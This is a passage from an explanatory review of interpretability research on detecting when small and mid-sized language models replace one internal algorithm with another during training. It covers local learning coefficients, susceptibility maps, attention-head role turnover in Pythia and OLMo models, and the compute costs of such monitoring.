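- **Deleting single heads.** They replaced a head's output with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that suffered most. For one second-layer head at the end of training, 98 percent of these involved closing a bracket, a quotation mark or a similar pair. One of the first-layer heads affected many of the same patterns by then. At step 8,500 it had instead helped to complete words such as "transactions".
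- **Path patching.** They deleted the group of first-layer heads but let the change reach only the second-layer bracket head. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, this began to raise the loss when they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. With unnested brackets, it had little effect by the end of training.
- **Weights.** They measured how strongly the second-layer heads read from the directions that the first-layer heads write to. These connections strengthened together during the fourth stage, while the connections from the same first-layer heads to the induction heads weakened.

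Wang, Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads lost some simple multigrams they had learned and began to support the second-layer heads, forming a circuit that nobody had described before. The path-patching test is good causal evidence for the connection to the bracket head, but the evidence for the rest of the circuit comes mainly from the weights.

The circuit was mostly new structure, since it let the network match nested brackets. Some predictions also moved from one head to another. At step 8,500, a first-layer head predicted "ago" after phrases such as "one year". By the end of training, a second-layer head that had earlier shown no sign of involvement made this prediction, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only as part of words like "Santiago". One head had replaced another, but the procedure may have stayed the same if both were recalling a memorised phrase.

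The detector also depended partly on a hypothesis. The researchers chose a one-layer transformer for comparison because they already suspected that simple multigrams would be displaced. The comparison might not have revealed a replacement that did not affect anything a one-layer transformer can do.

In some of the three additional training runs, the LLC of the whole network never went through the falling stage, but the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run. An alarm that depended on a fall in the whole-network LLC would therefore have missed the change in some runs.

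### Mapping a model by its susceptibilities

A newer method starts with fewer assumptions about what might have changed. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same small transformer using per-token susceptibilities. A per-token susceptibility measures how one component affects the prediction of one token in its context. To estimate it, researchers make small random changes to the component's weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. For each change, they record two quantities:

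- how much the overall loss rises
- the loss on the chosen token minus the overall loss

The susceptibility is the covariance of these two quantities with its sign reversed. Suppose three equally likely changes raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the token's loss exceeds the overall loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that damage to the component tends to harm this prediction more than the average one, which suggests that the component supports it. A positive value suggests that the component works against the prediction.

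Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. Wang, Baker and colleagues used the program UMAP to plot each token as a point on a map, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. They drew maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 and coloured the tokens by type, such as numbers, word endings and spaces.

The map was long and thin, like a snake, with tokens that most heads supported at one end and tokens that most heads opposed at the other. The direction along its length accounted for 95 percent of the variation at the end of training. The map thickened as the induction circuit formed, so the researchers could check it against a known event.

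They also found a cluster of space tokens they had not anticipated, which had separated from the rest by step 9,000 and later rejoined the body as a "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin follow other spaces, and the run of preceding spaces gets longer further out along the fin, in some cases reaching hundreds. This suggests that the network had learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads at once.

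Wang, Baker and colleagues do not fully explain how the counting works, and they don't identify an earlier algorithm that it replaced. The fin is therefore evidence that a general method can find unforeseen structure, but not that it can detect a switch from one algorithm to another. The result may also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because this one produced many separate space tokens. UMAP can distort distances, although the fin stayed separate at step 9,000 when the researchers changed its main setting.

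A later experiment makes it less likely that the fin is an artifact of the drawing method. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data. These changes stunted the spacing fin, produced a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters, and sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit.

They also trained transformers to recognise balanced brackets, using data on which two algorithms give the same answers. One algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second check but fails the first. Changing how often certain examples appeared in the training data changed the share of networks that learned each algorithm. The experiment compared separate networks rather than one network that switched algorithms,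 but its method could produce labelled examples for testing detectors.

### Heads that change roles while the algorithm persists

Larger models pose the opposite problem, because their components can change a great deal while the procedure seems to stay the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was the sentence completion that Sun and Toneva also used, in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply her name. They found that the trained models do this in three steps:

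1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score for "John".

In the 160-million-weight model, one of the copying heads acquired its role after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. In another task, choosing a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost this role late in training. Another head replaced it at the same time, and performance stayed roughly level.

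Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each of the three steps contributed at different checkpoints. For each step, they disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point in the computation. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads in the last step. The scores did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

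A detector that followed particular heads would therefore have raised alarms while the three-step procedure continued. These would have been false positives for a change of procedure, although the components had changed. The hypothesis-driven measure handled the turnover better because it followed the roles rather than the heads that filled them. But a score of 50 percent is compatible with another method growing alongside the known one. The researchers also warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

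Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested this stability in three models with about a billion active weights: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu looked for heads with a strong induction pattern at each checkpoint. All three models developed induction early, but the heads that had the pattern then overlapped by only about a third with those that had it at the end. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end.

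Xu then deleted heads that had lost or weakened the pattern and measured the change in accuracy on a synthetic induction task:

| Heads deleted | Later role | Change when the circuit formed | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in Pythia | Attend mostly to the first token | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| A group in OLMoE | Mixed | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| One head from that group | Finds earlier copies of the current token | Not reported | −3.1 points |

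The Pythia heads had left the circuit, but the single OLMoE head had switched to finding the earlier copy of the current token, which is also part of induction. A measure of the induction pattern would show a loss in both cases, so it can't distinguish a head that has left the circuit from one that has changed jobs within it. Accuracy at the end was only 4 to 5 percent, so even a drop of 3 or 4 points was large. Xu had one training run for each model, and other runs might reassign different heads.

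Some changes in language models may be real replacements. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yin and Steinhardt in which induction heads turned into "function vector" heads, which came to dominate learning from examples in the prompt. An alarm that tracked only heads would not distinguish this change from the handovers that Tigges and colleagues found.

### Obstacles at scale

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used 800 sampling updates to estimate the refined LLC of one head at one checkpoint. Measuring all 16 heads in their model therefore takes 12,800 updates, about a quarter of the number of steps in its training run. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and trained for 143,000 steps. With the same settings, measuring every head at one checkpoint would take 102,400 updates, or 72 percent of the number of training steps. Measuring every head at all 154 public checkpoints would take about 110 times the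 number of training steps.

An update takes about as much compute as a training step on the same amount of data, so smaller batches would reduce the compute needed. Measuring Pythia's 16 layers instead of its heads would take one-eighth as many updates, but changes within a layer might then cancel out. Tigges and colleagues used circuit searches that need less compute, but even these needed too much for them to run on the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights. For most of the smaller models, they checked the three-step algorithm at only about a third of the checkpoints.

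After the first 1,000 steps, the public Pythia checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads, so nobody can tell from the public checkpoints whether those heads replaced something else. A developer could save checkpoints more often, but would have to decide to do so before knowing when a switch might happen.

A large change could hide a small one that happens at the same time. In OLMo, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7 to 70 percent between two neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's sample, an increase of 161 heads out of 256. By Xu's measure, the final induction circuit had three heads. If a circuit that small had changed its algorithm in the same interval, a general alarm would probably have gone off because of the larger change, and a researcher who found that change might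 well have stopped looking.

In a transformer trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the true LLC, and there is no definitive test of whether a circuit is complete. But researchers can measure how often a score is high by chance. Xu did this for Pythia 1B by scoring heads on how much they attended to randomly chosen wrong positions. At five checkpoints, 99 percent of these chance scores were below about 2, while the best real induction heads scored between 125 and 192. However, the highest chance score ranged from 7 to 767 and exceeded the best real head's score at three of the five checkpoints. A monitor that searched many heads at many checkpoints for one extreme value would eventually find similarly high scores that arose by chance.

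### Detecting a change while training is under way

Barez and colleagues judge in their survey that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training, and nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition. They make the same criticism of nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour.

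A detector would be useful even if it raised an alarm only shortly after a replacement, because developers could still inspect the model before releasing it. But researchers would have to fix the alarm threshold in advance and use only the checkpoints available at the time. A rule based on a plateau in the LLC is harder to use this way, because later checkpoints may show that a brief flat stretch was noise.

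The survey's further claim that refined LLCs have been demonstrated only on toy models is slightly too strong, because Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also applied them to Pythia 70M. By comparing estimates on code and on general text, they identified the model's one previous-token head and most of its induction heads. But the circuit was already known and the model is still very small, so this doesn't show that the method can find an unknown circuit in a large model.

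### Combining the two kinds of detector

A general alarm can respond to an algorithm that nobody has described, while a progress measure can follow a known one accurately. Researchers could use the first to build the second:

1. Run an inexpensive general alarm on every checkpoint.
2. Find which components and inputs changed around the time of the alarm.
3. Propose an explanation of the old algorithm and the new one.
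4. Intervene on checkpoints from before and after the change to test the explanation.
5. Turn the confirmed explanation into a progress measure and apply it to the earlier checkpoints.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did much of this for the multigram circuit, although they relied partly on a prior guess to detect the change. After finding the circuit, they repeated the path-patching test throughout training, which showed when the bracket head began to depend on the first layer.

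Detection without a hypothesis can miss a replacement. One test that takes little compute is to average the weights of two checkpoints in different proportions and check whether the loss rises in between. Barez and colleagues explain that a rise suggests different mechanisms, but the lack of a rise does not show that the mechanism is the same. Training runs that branch from the same checkpoint tend to reach solutions with no such rise between them, except when they branch early in training, so the test could easily miss a late replacement. A more sensitive test would catch more replacements, but if they are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

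Localisation can fail when a mechanism is spread across many components, as the counting of spaces may be. To save computation, researchers could measure Pythia 1B's 16 layers first and then the eight heads in the layer that changed most. For two checkpoints, this would take 38,400 updates, about 27 percent as many as the training run. This approach would work poorly if every layer changed slightly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp change, so a sharp change may occur without any single component changing suddenly.

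**The explanation** may be wrong, or researchers may never find one. For the spacing fin, they know which tokens are involved but not how the network counts them. The dispute over group composition shows that even a detailed explanation can pass several tests and still be incomplete. Researchers also need to explain what the network did before the change. Otherwise they can't tell whether the network replaced an algorithm or gained an additional ability, which is the main uncertainty about the multigram circuit.

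The intervention should show that the network depends on the old algorithm before the change and on the new one afterwards, though a backup algorithm can hide this dependence. The test also needs controls. Xu compared each deletion at the end of training with four to eight deletions of random heads from the same layers, because a single random deletion could change accuracy by several points.

Deleting a component shows only that the network depends on it at that checkpoint. To show that a behaviour changed because a circuit formed, researchers have to alter how the circuit forms. One way is to change the training data, as Wang and Murfet did, but this requires more training runs, which would be very expensive for a large model.

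The progress measure may be too specific to the run that produced it. Of the four runs that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied, two developed two induction heads and two developed only one. A measure tied to particular heads would fail on a new run, so it should track the role those heads play, whichever heads play it, as Tigges and colleagues' measure does. Researchers should also test the measure on new runs, including some in which the algorithm doesn't change.
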